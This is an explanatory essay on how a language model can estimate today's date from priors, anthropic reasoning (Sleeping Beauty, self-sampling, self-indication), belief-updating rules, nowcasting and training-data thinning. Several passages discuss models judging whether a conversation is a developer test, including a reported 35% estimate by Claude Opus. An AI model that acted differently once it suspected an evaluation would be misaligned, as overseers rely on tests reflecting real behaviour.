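In general, the probability that something's remaining lifetime is at least *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). With 95% probability, its remaining lifetime is therefore between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott called the assumption behind this the Copernican principle, because Copernicus had denied that the Earth occupies a special place.

A model with no idea of its service life might use the rule to estimate one. But the rule requires a known age, and a model without a date doesn't know how long it has been in service. Even if it did, it would have to decide whether to trust the rule. Caves (2008) argued that the two usual derivations are flawed and that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. According to Caves, the Copernican principle does lead to a version of the rule, but that version doesn't allow predictions based on something's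 present age.

If we pick moments at random from the lifetimes of many things, 95% of those moments will fall in the middle 95% of a lifetime, but the probability may not be 95% once we know how old a particular thing is. Gott's rule gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180, and we reject that because we know how long people live. Gott has defended the rule by pointing out that it was correct for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, with one case still undecided. But a large group observed at an arbitrary moment should produce roughly that figure anyway, so the result doesn't show that the rule works for a leader who took office yesterday.

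We can also derive the rule from Bayes' theorem by assuming that the prior weight of a total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T* and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within that duration. Given an age *t*, the weight of each possible duration longer than *t* is then proportional to 1/*T*², and the probability of a total longer than (1 + *Y*)*t* is 1/(1 + *Y*), which is Gott's result. A prior of 1/*T* gives the same weight to durations between one and two days as to durations between one and two thousand years, and it can't be normalised. A model whose training data includes how long earlier models stayed in service has a much better prior.

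### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's principle is about how to divide credence within one possible history. A model that doesn't know how long it will be in service also has to divide its credence between histories of different lengths, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. They usually discuss this using a puzzle that Elga (2000) made famous in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

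Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and then again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows the procedure. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

*Halfers* answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and has learned nothing about the coin since, because she knew she would wake up however it landed. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

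Elga is a thirder, and has an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely, by the indifference principle. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after waking her. So the three possibilities (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday) each have a probability of 1/3.

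Halfers usually accept the equal split between the two tails days, which gives them 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each tails waking. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. She may then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet will land heads, as Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. The thirder answer also has an odd consequence, because Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 on Monday, even though she will have learned nothing unexpected. Elga accepts this and explains that on Monday, unlike on Sunday, the day is relevant to how the coin landed. Bostrom (2006) rejects both answers in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* and proposes a hybrid.

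### A model that serves for 6 or 24 months

Suppose a model will be in service for either 6 or 24 months, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and people use it the same amount in every month of service. If someone opens a conversation that doesn't include the date, how confident should the model be that it is still in its first six months of service?

The halfer's method keeps each history at its prior weight and spreads that weight evenly over the conversations in it. The present is certain to fall in the first six months if the model serves for 6 months, and has a 6/24 chance of doing so if it serves for 24. The overall probability that the present is in the first six months is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

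The thirder's method also weights each history by how many conversations it contains. The long history has four times as many as the short one, so it gets a weight of 0.8 and the short one gets 0.2. The result is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, or 40%.

| | Serves 6 months, now in months 1–6 | Serves 24 months, now in months 1–6 | Serves 24 months, now in months 7–24 | Total for months 1–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
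| Each history keeps its prior weight | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Histories weighted by conversations | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |

The 62.5% depends on assuming that finding oneself in a conversation is no evidence about how many conversations there are, since either history would contain some. This approach is called *self-sampling*. The 40% depends on assuming that it is evidence, and that it favours each history in proportion to its number of conversations, which is called *self-indication*. Teruji Thomas's *Doomsday and objective chance* derives versions of both from a single principle about how credences should follow objective chances.

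A model never observes that it is not in a conversation, so it may seem strange that "I am in a conversation" could be evidence. Dogramaci and colleagues explain this by adding an empty position to each possible world, which stands for the possibility that the world is real but one is never in it. In the example, the short history has a quarter as many conversations as the long one, so three-quarters of its probability goes to the empty position. Being in a conversation rules out the empty position, which lowers the probability of the short history from 0.5 to 0.2.

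We can test the two figures by supposing that the model then learns it is in its third month. Its credence that it will serve for only 6 months rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 80% under self-sampling, and to 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 50% under self-indication. If the developer will decide between the two service lives by tossing a fair coin at the end of the sixth month, 80% is hard to defend, because the model would be confidently predicting a coin toss three months away. Self-indication, which gave the 40% figure, avoids this problem because its 50% matches the coin's odds.

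The drawback of self-indication is that it favours histories with enormous numbers of conversations. Suppose a model assigns a 99% chance to serving for 24 months and a 1% chance to serving for 200 years. Weighting by conversations raises the chance of 200 years to just over 50% without any new evidence. If the possible numbers have no upper limit, the weighting can fail altogether. In Weatherson's last example, Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures his prisoners if it shows a six. Otherwise he releases them, makes two duplicates of each, and rolls again. The number of prisoners doubles each round, with a 5/6 chance of a further round, so the expected number is infinite and the weights can't be normalised. Weighting by conversations is safe only if very long service lives are improbable enough to begin with.

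Both figures are also correct answers to ordinary statistical questions. If half of a thousand such models serve for 6 months and half for 24, 40% of all their conversations take place in a model's first six months. Calculating this share separately for each model and averaging the results gives 62.5%. The 40% figure is better for a developer who wants users to get the right date as often as possible, because it is the share of all conversations.

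### Which positions count

So far we have counted only conversations with users. The *reference class* is the set of positions over which someone spreads credence, and the answer can depend heavily on what it includes.

Self-sampling's answer depends even on positions that the model knows it isn't in. Dogramaci and colleagues show this by adding Beauty's Sunday to the count. She can easily tell Sunday from the wakings, yet including it changes a halfer's credence in tails on waking from 1/2 to 4/7, and adding more such positions brings it closer to the thirder's 2/3. Similarly, if we add conversations with other models to the 6-or-24-month example, equal in number to 24 months of this model's use, self-sampling gives 46% instead of 62.5%. With 120 months' worth, it gives 42%. Self-indication gives 40% in every case, so the model doesn't have to decide which other conversations are relevant.

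Under either rule, the model must still decide how to treat positions it can't tell apart from its own. Before release, developers have a model answer large numbers of prompts in training and testing, and some of these look just like messages from users. Suppose that users send 90 million undated messages of a certain kind over a model's lifetime, and that the developer sent 10 million like them in tests before release. If tests count, the model should be 10% confident that it hasn't been released yet. With 90 million tests, it should be 50% confident. Much as Dr Evil could try to save himself by making more brains, a developer could move the model's best estimate of the date by running more tests.

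On Elga's definition, a test of the finished model counts if its text matches a user's. Training is less clear, since the weights are still changing and a half-trained model may not be in the same state as the finished one. Builes's version includes every position compatible with one's evidence, so it may include training, because a model that sees only a short question may have no evidence that its training is over. Counting copies that people run privately makes the estimated date later, since anyone can download published weights and keep using them for years after the company has replaced the model. Nobody records how often this happens.

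One response is to count such positions but give them less weight. Dogramaci and colleagues examine a discount for positions in which one would be deceived, with a view to cosmological theories on which most observers with our experiences are brains that form by chance and last only a moment. A test that imitates a real user is also deceptive in a way, and a discount factor of 0.1 would make the 10 million tests count as 1 million and lower the 10% to about 1%. But under self-sampling, the discount can make someone about 65% confident that a fair coin will land heads before anyone has tossed it, merely because heads would lead to a later position with deception and tails to one without it. Self-indication avoids this result. The case for a discount is also weaker for a model than for a person, because tests are a routine part of building models rather than a far-fetched sceptical possibility.

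Another response is to choose the reference class by what the answer is for. Adlam argues that, from a practical point of view, purely self-locating credences only express our goals, so practical rationality alone can't dictate what they should be. If the goal is for users to get the right date, a developer can leave out training and tests, where nobody relies on the answers, and include private copies, where people do. If the developer also wants the model to notice when it is in a test, the reference class has to include tests.

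## Updating belief about the date on evidence

Dividing credence among conversations gives a model beliefs about the date before it reads the first message. Many first messages should change those beliefs, because they contain a date, a file or the name of something new. Conditionalization handled this well in the example of the unfamiliar phone, which moved credence from 2026 to 2027. But it fails when time passes between one belief and the next. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, and the best one may differ between a model that starts every conversation without a memory and an agent that works for days.

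### Why certainty about the time gets stuck

Let P₁ be someone's credences before she learns E, and P₂ her credences afterwards. For any hypothesis H, conditionalization requires

P₂(H) = P₁(H | E) = P₁(H and E) / P₁(E)

If she is already certain of H, she considers "H and E" exactly as probable as E alone. Her updated probability for H is the first probability divided by the second, which is 1 whatever E is, so she stays certain of H permanently. That does no harm if H is "Lead has atomic number 82". But if H is "It is noon" and she is certain of it at noon, she has to stay certain of it at one o'clock and at every later time.

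The rule also fails in the other direction. At noon she assigns probability 0 to "It is 12:01", so when her clock then shows 12:01, the formula divides by 0 and gives no answer. Under this rule, Perry's professor, who was certain at half past eleven that it was not yet noon, could never have come to believe that it was noon, so he would have missed his meeting.

Frank Arntzenius, who gave the example of a prisoner losing track of time in his cell, was among the first to point out the problem, in "Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" (2003). The problem undermines Lewis's remark that decision theory can switch to centred worlds and otherwise stay the same. Meacham calls that position untenable in "Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs" (2008). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later conceded in a footnote that more was needed.

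Richard Jeffrey devised a version of the rule for evidence that leaves some doubt, but Namjoong Kim showed that it fails just as badly for beliefs about the time. Both rules assume that a hypothesis stays true or stays false while evidence about it comes in. Miriam Schoenfield has suggested updating on the fact that one has learned something instead of on the thing learned, but Bradley argues in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning* that this doesn't solve the problem either. The sentence "I have just learned that it is noon" is also true at noon and false an hour later.

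### Starting afresh from a prior

One repair is to stop updating earlier credences and start each time from a fixed *hypothetical prior*, which Meacham describes as the credences someone ought to have with no evidence at all. To work out what to believe now, a person takes this prior over centred worlds, sets every centred world that her present evidence excludes to 0, and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. At 12:01 she goes back to the prior and excludes everything that doesn't fit a clock showing 12:01. She never uses her earlier certainty that it was noon, so it doesn't affect the result. This is still a form of conditionalizing, which may help explain why the LessWrong post *person moments make sense of anthropics* can maintain that Arntzenius's cases give no reason to abandon conditionalization.

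The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended a view that supports this repair. According to *time-slice rationality*, what someone should believe at a given moment depends on the evidence she has then, including her memories. Her past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. Two people with the same evidence should therefore believe the same things, even if one of them changed her mind this morning.

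The known difficulty is that beliefs can drift merely because time passes. Suppose someone watching an accurate clock thinks at nine o'clock that two histories, A and B, are equally likely. Her prior must then give equal weight to "A, at 9:00" and "B, at 9:00", but no rule so far connects these weights to the ones for 9:01. A minute later she might be 90% confident of A, having learned only that a minute has passed. Meacham can prevent this by adding a principle that the ratio of weights between successive times must be the same in both histories, but he considers it contrived.

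Combining such a principle with Elga's rule of equal credence leads to another problem. Meacham imagines someone who gives a small credence to a world where scientists keep making brains in vats in exactly her state of mind. As the number of brains grows, her credence in that world rises until she is nearly certain of it. The same could happen to a computer agent. Suppose it is 1% confident that its developer doubles the number of identical copies of it every hour, and otherwise thinks there is only one. After seven hours there would be 128 copies, which moves the odds from 1:99 to 128:99. The agent is now 56% confident that the copying is going on, although it has observed nothing to suggest this.

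### Keeping histories and positions separate

Meacham's own proposal in 2008, *compartmentalized conditionalization*, also starts from a hypothetical prior but updates in two stages. It first divides credence among all the histories that the evidence doesn't rule out entirely, in proportion to their full priors. It then divides each history's share among the positions in that history that the evidence still allows.

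Meacham compares the two rules using two histories, A and B, with two positions each, all four equally likely. Evidence then excludes one of the positions in A. Under the simpler rule, the three remaining positions get 1/3 each, so A's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, A stays at 1/2 because it could still be the true history. This rule also prevents drift between histories, because each history's prior doesn't depend on the time.

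Compartmentalized conditionalization would avoid an awkward result in the example of the model that serves for either 6 or 24 months. Under self-sampling, the model became 80% confident of a short service life once it learned that it was in its third month. For an undated message that any history would contain, compartmentalized conditionalization gives the same 62.5% probability of being in the first six months as self-sampling does. But learning that it is the third month rules out neither history, so the model's credence in each stays at 50%, which matches the odds of the developer's coin toss.

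Meacham himself raises the main difficulty with a variation on Sleeping Beauty. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on one day and a white room on the other. If it lands heads, she wakes once, and a second coin decides the room's colour. Before she opens her eyes, her credence in heads is 1/2. Seeing a black room rules out half of the heads histories but none of the tails histories, since every tails history includes a black room. Her credence in heads therefore falls to (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3. A white room would have had the same effect, so she knew before looking that she would become less confident of heads.

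Meacham replies that the sceptical conclusions one can draw from such cases affect only people who are considering a very artificial set of possibilities. But this situation is ordinary for a language model, because a longer service life does contain a greater variety of messages. Suppose a model starts with equal credence in a 6-month and a 24-month service life, and the longer one contains four times as many conversations. It then reads an opening message so unusual that the chance of anyone sending it is 1% during the shorter life and about 4% during the longer one. Its credence in the longer life rises from 50% to 80%, and its credence that it is in the first six months falls from 62.5% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. A model following this rule would therefore give a later estimate of the date to a user who made a spelling mistake than to one who wrote "hello".

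### Updating only what doesn't shift with time

A more cautious repair restricts ordinary conditionalization to claims whose truth doesn't change over time. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, illustrates this with Olga, who wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m." It must have reset during the night, though she is sure it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock is blinking "2 p.m." How confident should she be that it is now afternoon?

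Olga can't use ordinary conditionalization here, because when she first woke she was certain that the clock did not read 2 p.m. Titelbaum's restricted rule applies between two times only if she is still certain of everything she was certain of at the earlier time. He therefore sets aside every sentence containing "now" and keeps sentences such as "The second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon". She loses no certainties among these, so the rule applies to them. Her new credence that the second waking is in the afternoon equals her earlier credence in the same claim, given that the clock would read 2 p.m. at that waking. Because she knows that "now" is her second waking, this is also her credence that it is afternoon now.

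The translation requires a description that doesn't depend on the time and that she is sure picks out the present moment. Titelbaum points out that people can lack such a description, as Sleeping Beauty does when she wakes not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. His paper develops another strategy for these cases and concludes that Beauty should become less confident that the coin landed heads. His later book, *Quitting Certainties* (2013), extends his approach to memory loss, which also makes people lose certainties. A language model is in Beauty's position whenever someone opens with a common phrase, since "the conversation that begins with *hello*" describes millions of conversations.

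### Moving beliefs forward

The remaining repair lets beliefs about the time change as time passes. If I am sure on Sunday that it is Sunday, a day later that belief should have become the belief that it is Monday. Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), turns this into a two-step rule. First, in each possible history that the believer takes seriously, she moves the time marked as present forward to when new information next arrives, keeping the probabilities the same. Then she conditionalizes on that information.

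Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, gives a similar rule. My new credence in a claim should equal my old credence that it would be true of me at my next moment, given that I would then receive the evidence I did in fact receive. In one of his examples, someone is sure that Mount St Helens will erupt either now or at the next moment, and thinks the two equally likely. Her credence in "Mount St Helens has erupted" is 1/2 now and rises to 1 at the next moment, even though she has learned nothing new about the volcano.

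When nobody knows how much time has passed, some versions of the rule move the marked time according to the believer's later sense of how long it has been. Schwarz argues in the blog post *Belief update* that this gives the wrong results. Suppose doctors are about to put you into a coma. You are 90% confident they will wake you after a week and 10% confident they will wake you after a day. You also know that it will feel like about a day either way, because nobody's sense of time works in a coma. When you wake, you should ignore the feeling and remain 90% confident that it has been a week.

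Suppose you were 90% confident that you would sleep for a week and 10% confident that you would sleep for a day, but on waking your sense of time gives 1% to a week and 90% to a day. If you use that sense of time to move your earlier beliefs forward, the week gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the day gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Knowing that you are awake excludes the other combinations, which leaves you 91% confident that you slept for only a day. Schwarz avoids this result by using your earlier expectations about when you would next receive information and treating any later feeling about the time as ordinary evidence.

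Rules of this kind have trouble with believers who split. If someone is certain that she is about to divide into two people in identical situations, Meacham's formula gives each of the two a credence of 1, which is impossible because the credences add up to 2. Meacham offers two ways of scaling them down, and Schwarz proposes a general rule for such cases in *Belief update across fission* (2014). The rules also have trouble with a believer who has just come into existence, because she has no earlier beliefs to update. Meacham considers ignoring the possibility of having just come into existence, but prefers to let a believer give it any credence that is consistent with her others.

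### A new conversation and an agent that runs for days

A model at the start of a conversation has no earlier credences about the time that it could move forward. Because many conversations start from the same weights, every opening message is something like a case of splitting. *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* describes what Schwarz calls the most popular rule among philosophers, which is to update on the part of the evidence that isn't about one's position and then move to the point where the evidence is true. The rule assumes that the evidence is true only once in each history, which fails for an ordinary greeting because many conversations open with the same one.

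It is therefore natural for the model to start afresh from the prior fixed by its training and combine it with the context window, which contains all the present evidence. Drift between one moment and the next is a minor worry because each conversation is a separate problem. The same holds within a conversation because the model works out each reply from the same weights and the whole text so far. If a user wrote "It's noon" twenty messages ago, the model only has to read that as evidence that it was noon when the user wrote it, and has no earlier certainty to abandon.

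The model must still divide its credence between long and short service lives. Builes (2020), in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, argues that anyone who accepts time-slice rationality should hold that purely indexical information is never evidence about anything else, whereas Titelbaum uses Sleeping Beauty to argue that it can be. A developer who mainly wants users to get the right date can weight all conversations equally without waiting for this dispute to be settled. In the 6-or-24-month example, that gives 40%, however unusual the user's wording is.

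An agent that runs for days is closer to Schwarz's patient. The model issues commands and reads the results, and hours may pass between a command and its output. In the text the output comes straight after the command, so it can look as though no time has passed, and an agent that relied on this impression would make the patient's mistake.

Suppose the agent starts a job at 8 p.m. on 1 December, expecting it to take one hour with probability 0.3 and six hours with probability 0.7. When the output arrives without a timestamp, the agent should be 70% confident that it is already 2 December. But suppose the output is an error message, which the agent would expect from 80% of one-hour runs and 10% of six-hour runs. The probability of a one-hour run that ends in this error is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and for a six-hour run it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that it is still 1 December therefore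 rises from 30% to 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or 77%. Reading the computer's clock would be better, but the agent will do this only if it realises that its last reading may be out of date.

Long tasks can also outgrow the context window, so the agent may have to continue from a summary of its earlier work. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* suggests a separate rule for rearranging beliefs after forgetting. An agent can avoid much of the trouble by following Titelbaum's approach when it takes notes. For example, it can write "The backup started at 8 p.m. on 1 December and the report is due on 2 December" instead of "The backup is running and the report is due tomorrow", which is false or misleading a day later. The dated note needs no adjustment, so the agent only has to keep updating its belief about the present time.

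### When everything points to November 2025

These repairs don't protect a model from a bad starting point. Suppose a model must decide whether it is November 2025 or still 2024. The user says it is November 2025, and a web search returns pages dated that month. If it is November 2025, the probability of this evidence is 0.9, since searches occasionally fail. If it is still 2024, the probability is 0.01, since someone must have faked the pages or be running a test.

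If the model's prior for November 2025 is 0.001, Bayes' rule gives

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.0009 / 0.01089 ≈ 0.08

So the model assigns a probability of 8% to the date being November 2025 and 92% to someone deceiving it. With a prior of 0.5, the same evidence and formula give 0.45 ÷ 0.455, or 99%. The model that rejects the date has updated correctly. The evidence is ninety times likelier if the date is right than if someone is deceiving the model, but that isn't enough to overcome a prior of one in a thousand. With a prior of 0, no evidence would be enough, because conditionalization cannot revise a certainty.

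A model can also go wrong by suspecting fakes too readily. In the last column of this table, the probability of seeing the evidence if the year is 2024 rises from 0.01 to 0.5, as if half of that year's conversations were staged this way.

| Prior for November 2025 | Posterior if the evidence has probability 0.01 in 2024 | Posterior if it has probability 0.5 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8% | 0.2% |
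| 0.01 | 48% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 64% |

More search results add little evidence, because they are not independent of one another. Anyone who had built a fake search tool would make all its results agree, so the tenth page is hardly more surprising on the deception hypothesis than the first was. A suspicious model could read a hundred pages and remain close to 8%, whereas a second piece of evidence as strong as the first, and independent of it, would take the model to 89%.

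Evidence is more useful when it would be hard to fake. In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, a blog post from May 2026, Steve Phelps asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that their conversation was an evaluation. The model answered 35%, but only 10% if he had first spent twenty turns fixing a faulty software test, since evaluators would rarely do that much work. It would also help to consider separately whether the conversation is a test and what the date is. Developers run tests in November 2025 too, often with the correct date and real search results, so "this may be a test" is a poor reason to conclude that it is still 2024.

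A model might give the later date a prior of 0.001 because it treats the last date it has read much about as the present. That may be part of why Gemini 3 refused to believe that it was 2025. What a model can know about its own situation supports a much higher prior. If a model's training text ended in October 2024 and its release lag was between the 63 and 129 days of the two Fable models, it reached the public between January and March 2025. Apart from the developer's own tests, it would have had no conversations in 2024. Even a prior of 0.5 for the later date would then be far too low, and the developer should correct the prior instead of trying to make the model reason better about search results.

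### Clues in a conversation

With a reasonable prior, a stated date normally settles what today's date is. Without one, other details can narrow it down. A file's timestamp gives only the earliest that today could be, and how much later it might be depends on the kind of file. A server log updated every minute will have an entry from just before someone copied it, whereas a tax return may sit untouched for years. In a folder of many files, the newest timestamp is the most informative, and the older ones add little.

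A weekday paired with a date is evidence about the year that is easy to overlook. Suppose a user mentions in passing that Friday is the 13th of November. Between 2021 and 2036, that is true only in 2026, so a model that can do the arithmetic can infer the year.

Product names and version numbers can date a conversation because companies release them in order. An unfamiliar name is weaker evidence than a new version number, because the model may never have come across the product or the user may have misspelt it. If a program was at version 6 in the training data, version 7 almost certainly came out later. Unfamiliar events also need care, since the user may be describing something obscure, invented or misremembered. Several unfamiliar details that fit together, such as a new minister, a new law and a court case about the law, are better evidence than one.

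*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, another post by Phelps from the same month, contains transcripts of models drawing such inferences. Phelps asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world since their training cutoff, and to give their evidence and confidence for each conclusion. He ran Opus twice, in Anthropic's web app and in its programming tool, Claude Code. All four contexts already included the date, 9 May 2026. In the web app, Opus also inferred from the identifier "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001" that Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 around 1 October 2025. In Claude Code, it noticed that the computer ran Linux version 7.0, while it remembered roughly 6.13. It concluded that Linux had advanced since its training, but with only medium confidence because the version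 number might have been peculiar to that distribution.

Phelps also had the models mark each inference as "ordinary" if anyone with the same evidence could draw it, or "anthropic" if it depended on the model's own status as an observer. The models didn't apply these labels very reliably. In Claude Code, Opus concluded that about four months had passed since its cutoff and marked this inference as anthropic, although its prompt gave both dates and anyone could have subtracted one from the other. Phelps acknowledges having no direct evidence that the models reported their prompts accurately.

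The web version of Opus was highly confident that its prompt gave the date as 9 May 2026 but slightly less confident that this was the real date, because a test could use a frozen one. That distinction is sensible, and wrong dates have more common causes than tests. A developer may have typed the date into a prompt months ago, or a computer may have lost power and restarted with its clock at a default setting. People also rerun old conversations to compare models, with the original dates still in them. Errors like these nearly always make the date too early. If nine in ten prompts like this one have a live date and the rest have an old one that somebody typed, the model should be 90% confident of the stated date and give most of the remaining 10% to later dates.

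A date before the end of the model's training data can't be today's date. If a model has detailed memories of 2025 and its prompt gives the year as 2023, it can conclude that the clock is wrong, the prompt is old or someone made the date up. The model should expect a date some months after its training cutoff.

In role-play and historical exercises, the stated date may not be meant as a claim about the present. A teacher might write "It is 3 July 1914 and you are advising the Kaiser", and would be as likely to write it in 2026 as in 2028, so the prompt gives the model no reason to change its estimate of the current date. The model can advise the Kaiser as though it were 1914, but if the teacher interrupts the exercise to ask how many days are left until the end of term, it should use its own estimate.

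## Estimating the present from delayed data

Most of the examples so far used invented release lags and service lives. When a conversation contains no clue to the date, a model's estimate is only as good as these figures, so it should use real ones where it can. It can also borrow methods from nowcasting, in which economists and epidemiologists estimate the present from data that arrive late.

### Nowcasting economic growth

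Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what an economy produces in a quarter. Statisticians publish it weeks after the quarter ends, but many monthly figures come out sooner. Central banks have long combined judgement with "bridge equations", small models that predict a quarter's growth from one or a few monthly series. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents a model that can use about 200 US series at once. These series come out in thirty-five releases a month.

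The series don't all end in the same month. When US statisticians publish industrial production, the newest figure is for the previous month, whereas a business survey covers the month in which it appears. In late March, someone estimating growth for the first quarter might have these figures:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey | available | available | available |
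| Industrial production | available | available | missing |
| Foreign trade | available | missing | missing |

Giannone and colleagues call this the "jagged edge" of the data. An economist could make every series end in January by ignoring later data, but that would throw away the most recent information.

Their method uses the tidy version only for its first step, which is to work out how the series move together. Most of them rise and fall with the economy as a whole, so a few common factors can summarise them. With a single factor, the value of series *i* in month *t* is

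x(*i*, *t*) = μ(*i*) + λ(*i*) × F(*t*) + ξ(*i*, *t*)

In this equation, μ is the average of the series, F is the common factor, λ is how strongly the series responds to that factor, and ξ is the part specific to that series in that month. The second step returns to the full, jagged data and estimates the factor for each month, giving less weight to noisier series. A missing figure is treated as having infinite noise, so it gets no weight. The last step predicts GDP growth from the estimated factors.

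Suppose, for example, that before any March figures arrive, the best estimate of the March factor is 0, with a variance of 1. A survey then measures the factor as 2, with a noise variance of 1. The old estimate and the survey are equally precise, so they get equal weight. The new estimate is 1, with a variance of 0.5. Without the survey, the estimate would stay at 0 and the variance at 1. In months with no figures, the method forecasts the factor from its past behaviour.

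If nobody revises old figures, each release either reduces the expected error or leaves it unchanged, and the size of the reduction measures how informative the release is. In practice, statisticians regularly revise old figures. The factor estimates should still be reliable if the revisions to different series are mostly unrelated, because such revisions tend to cancel out.

### The record of GDPNow

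The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, part of the US central bank, publishes a running nowcast of GDP called *GDPNow*. The model predicts thirteen components of GDP separately, fills in missing monthly figures with techniques like those of Giannone and colleagues, and adds the components up. The bank updates the nowcast six or seven times a month. Staff do not adjust the result by judgement, and they do not change the code until the official estimate for the quarter is out.

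GDPNow produced its first nowcast for the first quarter of 2026 on 20 February, when the quarter was just over half gone. On 9 April, after the quarter had ended, the nowcast was an annual rate of 1.3%. The last update was due on 29 April, a day before the first official estimate, with the second and third estimates planned for May and June.

GDPNow forecasts the first official estimate of GDP growth. Its final nowcasts missed that estimate by 0.77 percentage points on average between the third quarter of 2011 and the second quarter of 2025. The root-mean-squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 1.17 points. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, an average miss of 0.77 would imply a root-mean-squared error of about 0.97, so a few very large misses must have raised the actual figure.

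Nowcasts became less accurate during the pandemic. According to the Atlanta Fed (2022), GDPNow's average error was about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from then until May 2022. Human judgement helped only a little, since the average error in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of forecasters rose from 0.5 to 1.7 points. The day before one official release in 2022, GDPNow projected growth of 0.4% and professional forecasters expected about 1%, but the release showed that the economy had shrunk.

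The average of 0.77 therefore overstates the error to expect in a calm year and badly understates it in a crisis. An estimate of today's date from past release lags has the same weakness. It will work well while developers keep releasing models at roughly the old pace, but could be far off if, say, a new approval procedure adds half a year to the lag.

### Correcting for late reports

Someone who falls ill on Monday may see a doctor on Wednesday, and the laboratory may not report the result until Friday. If a health department counts cases by the day people fell ill, its counts for the last few days are too low and keep rising as reports come in. The simplest correction divides each count by the share of reports that normally arrive in the time available:

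estimated total = reports so far / share that has normally arrived by now

Suppose the department has 120 reports of people who fell ill two days ago, and 40% of reports normally arrive within two days. The estimated total is 120 / 0.4 = 300. The department estimates the 40% from earlier days, for which nearly all reports have arrived.

Without the correction, a steady outbreak looks as if it were ending. In this illustrative table, exactly 300 people fall ill every day:

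| Days since they fell ill | 14 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports in | 100% | 95% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Reports so far | 300 | 285 | 210 | 120 | 30 |

The corrected figures are uncertain, especially for the latest days. If each case independently has a 40% chance of reaching the department within two days, the 95% range around the estimate of 300 is roughly 260 to 340. The range for yesterday, based on 30 reports, is about 200 to 400.

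A change in the delay can cause a larger error than chance. If a public holiday slows the laboratories so that only 30% of reports arrive within two days, 120 reports imply 400 cases, but the department will still calculate 300 because it assumes the usual 40%. It will also underestimate cases if it measures delays only among people who fell ill this week, because their slowest reports haven't arrived yet and the delays look shorter than they are.

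### Why the last months before a cutoff look thin

Writing about events accumulates in much the same way, but over years. A flood in June 2026 gets news reports that week, an insurers' estimate in the autumn, an official inquiry the following year, and passing mentions in books long afterwards. If a model's training text ends in June 2026, it includes only the news reports. The text will also contain far less about the spring of 2026 than about the spring of 2023, even if as much happened in both.

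The next table gives illustrative figures for a training cutoff at the end of June 2026, assuming that people eventually write 100 units of text about each month and take five years to do so.

| Month written about | July 2021 | July 2024 | July 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of writing by the cutoff | 60 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Units in the training text | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 10 |

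A model that placed its cutoff where the text falls to half its usual volume would estimate July 2025, nearly a year too early. Its estimate of today's date would be too early by the same amount, because it would count the release lag from that month.

The epidemiologists' correction divides 35 units by 0.35, 20 by 0.2 and so on, which gives 100 for every month up to June 2026. These shares depend on how long before the cutoff each month fell, and the cutoff is unknown, but the model can test candidate dates. Of December 2025, June 2026 and December 2026, only June 2026 fits. December 2025 is impossible if the model recalls reports of events that happened in April 2026. A December 2026 cutoff would leave the model with about 35 units on July 2026, and it has none.

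A language model can't count the documents it learned from, so it has to go by how much it can recall about a month, which presumably depends on how much it has read about that month. A rougher rule is therefore more practical. The cutoff can't be earlier than the latest month from which the model recalls actual events, however few. Plans and predictions don't count, because people wrote about the 2028 Olympics years in advance.

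Thinning would also help explain the five-month gap between the two cutoffs that Anthropic gives for Claude Haiku 4.5. It affects what a model knows about language models, too. At the model's cutoff, people have written far more about language models that are two or three years old than about the newest ones, so the release lags it knows best may be out of date.

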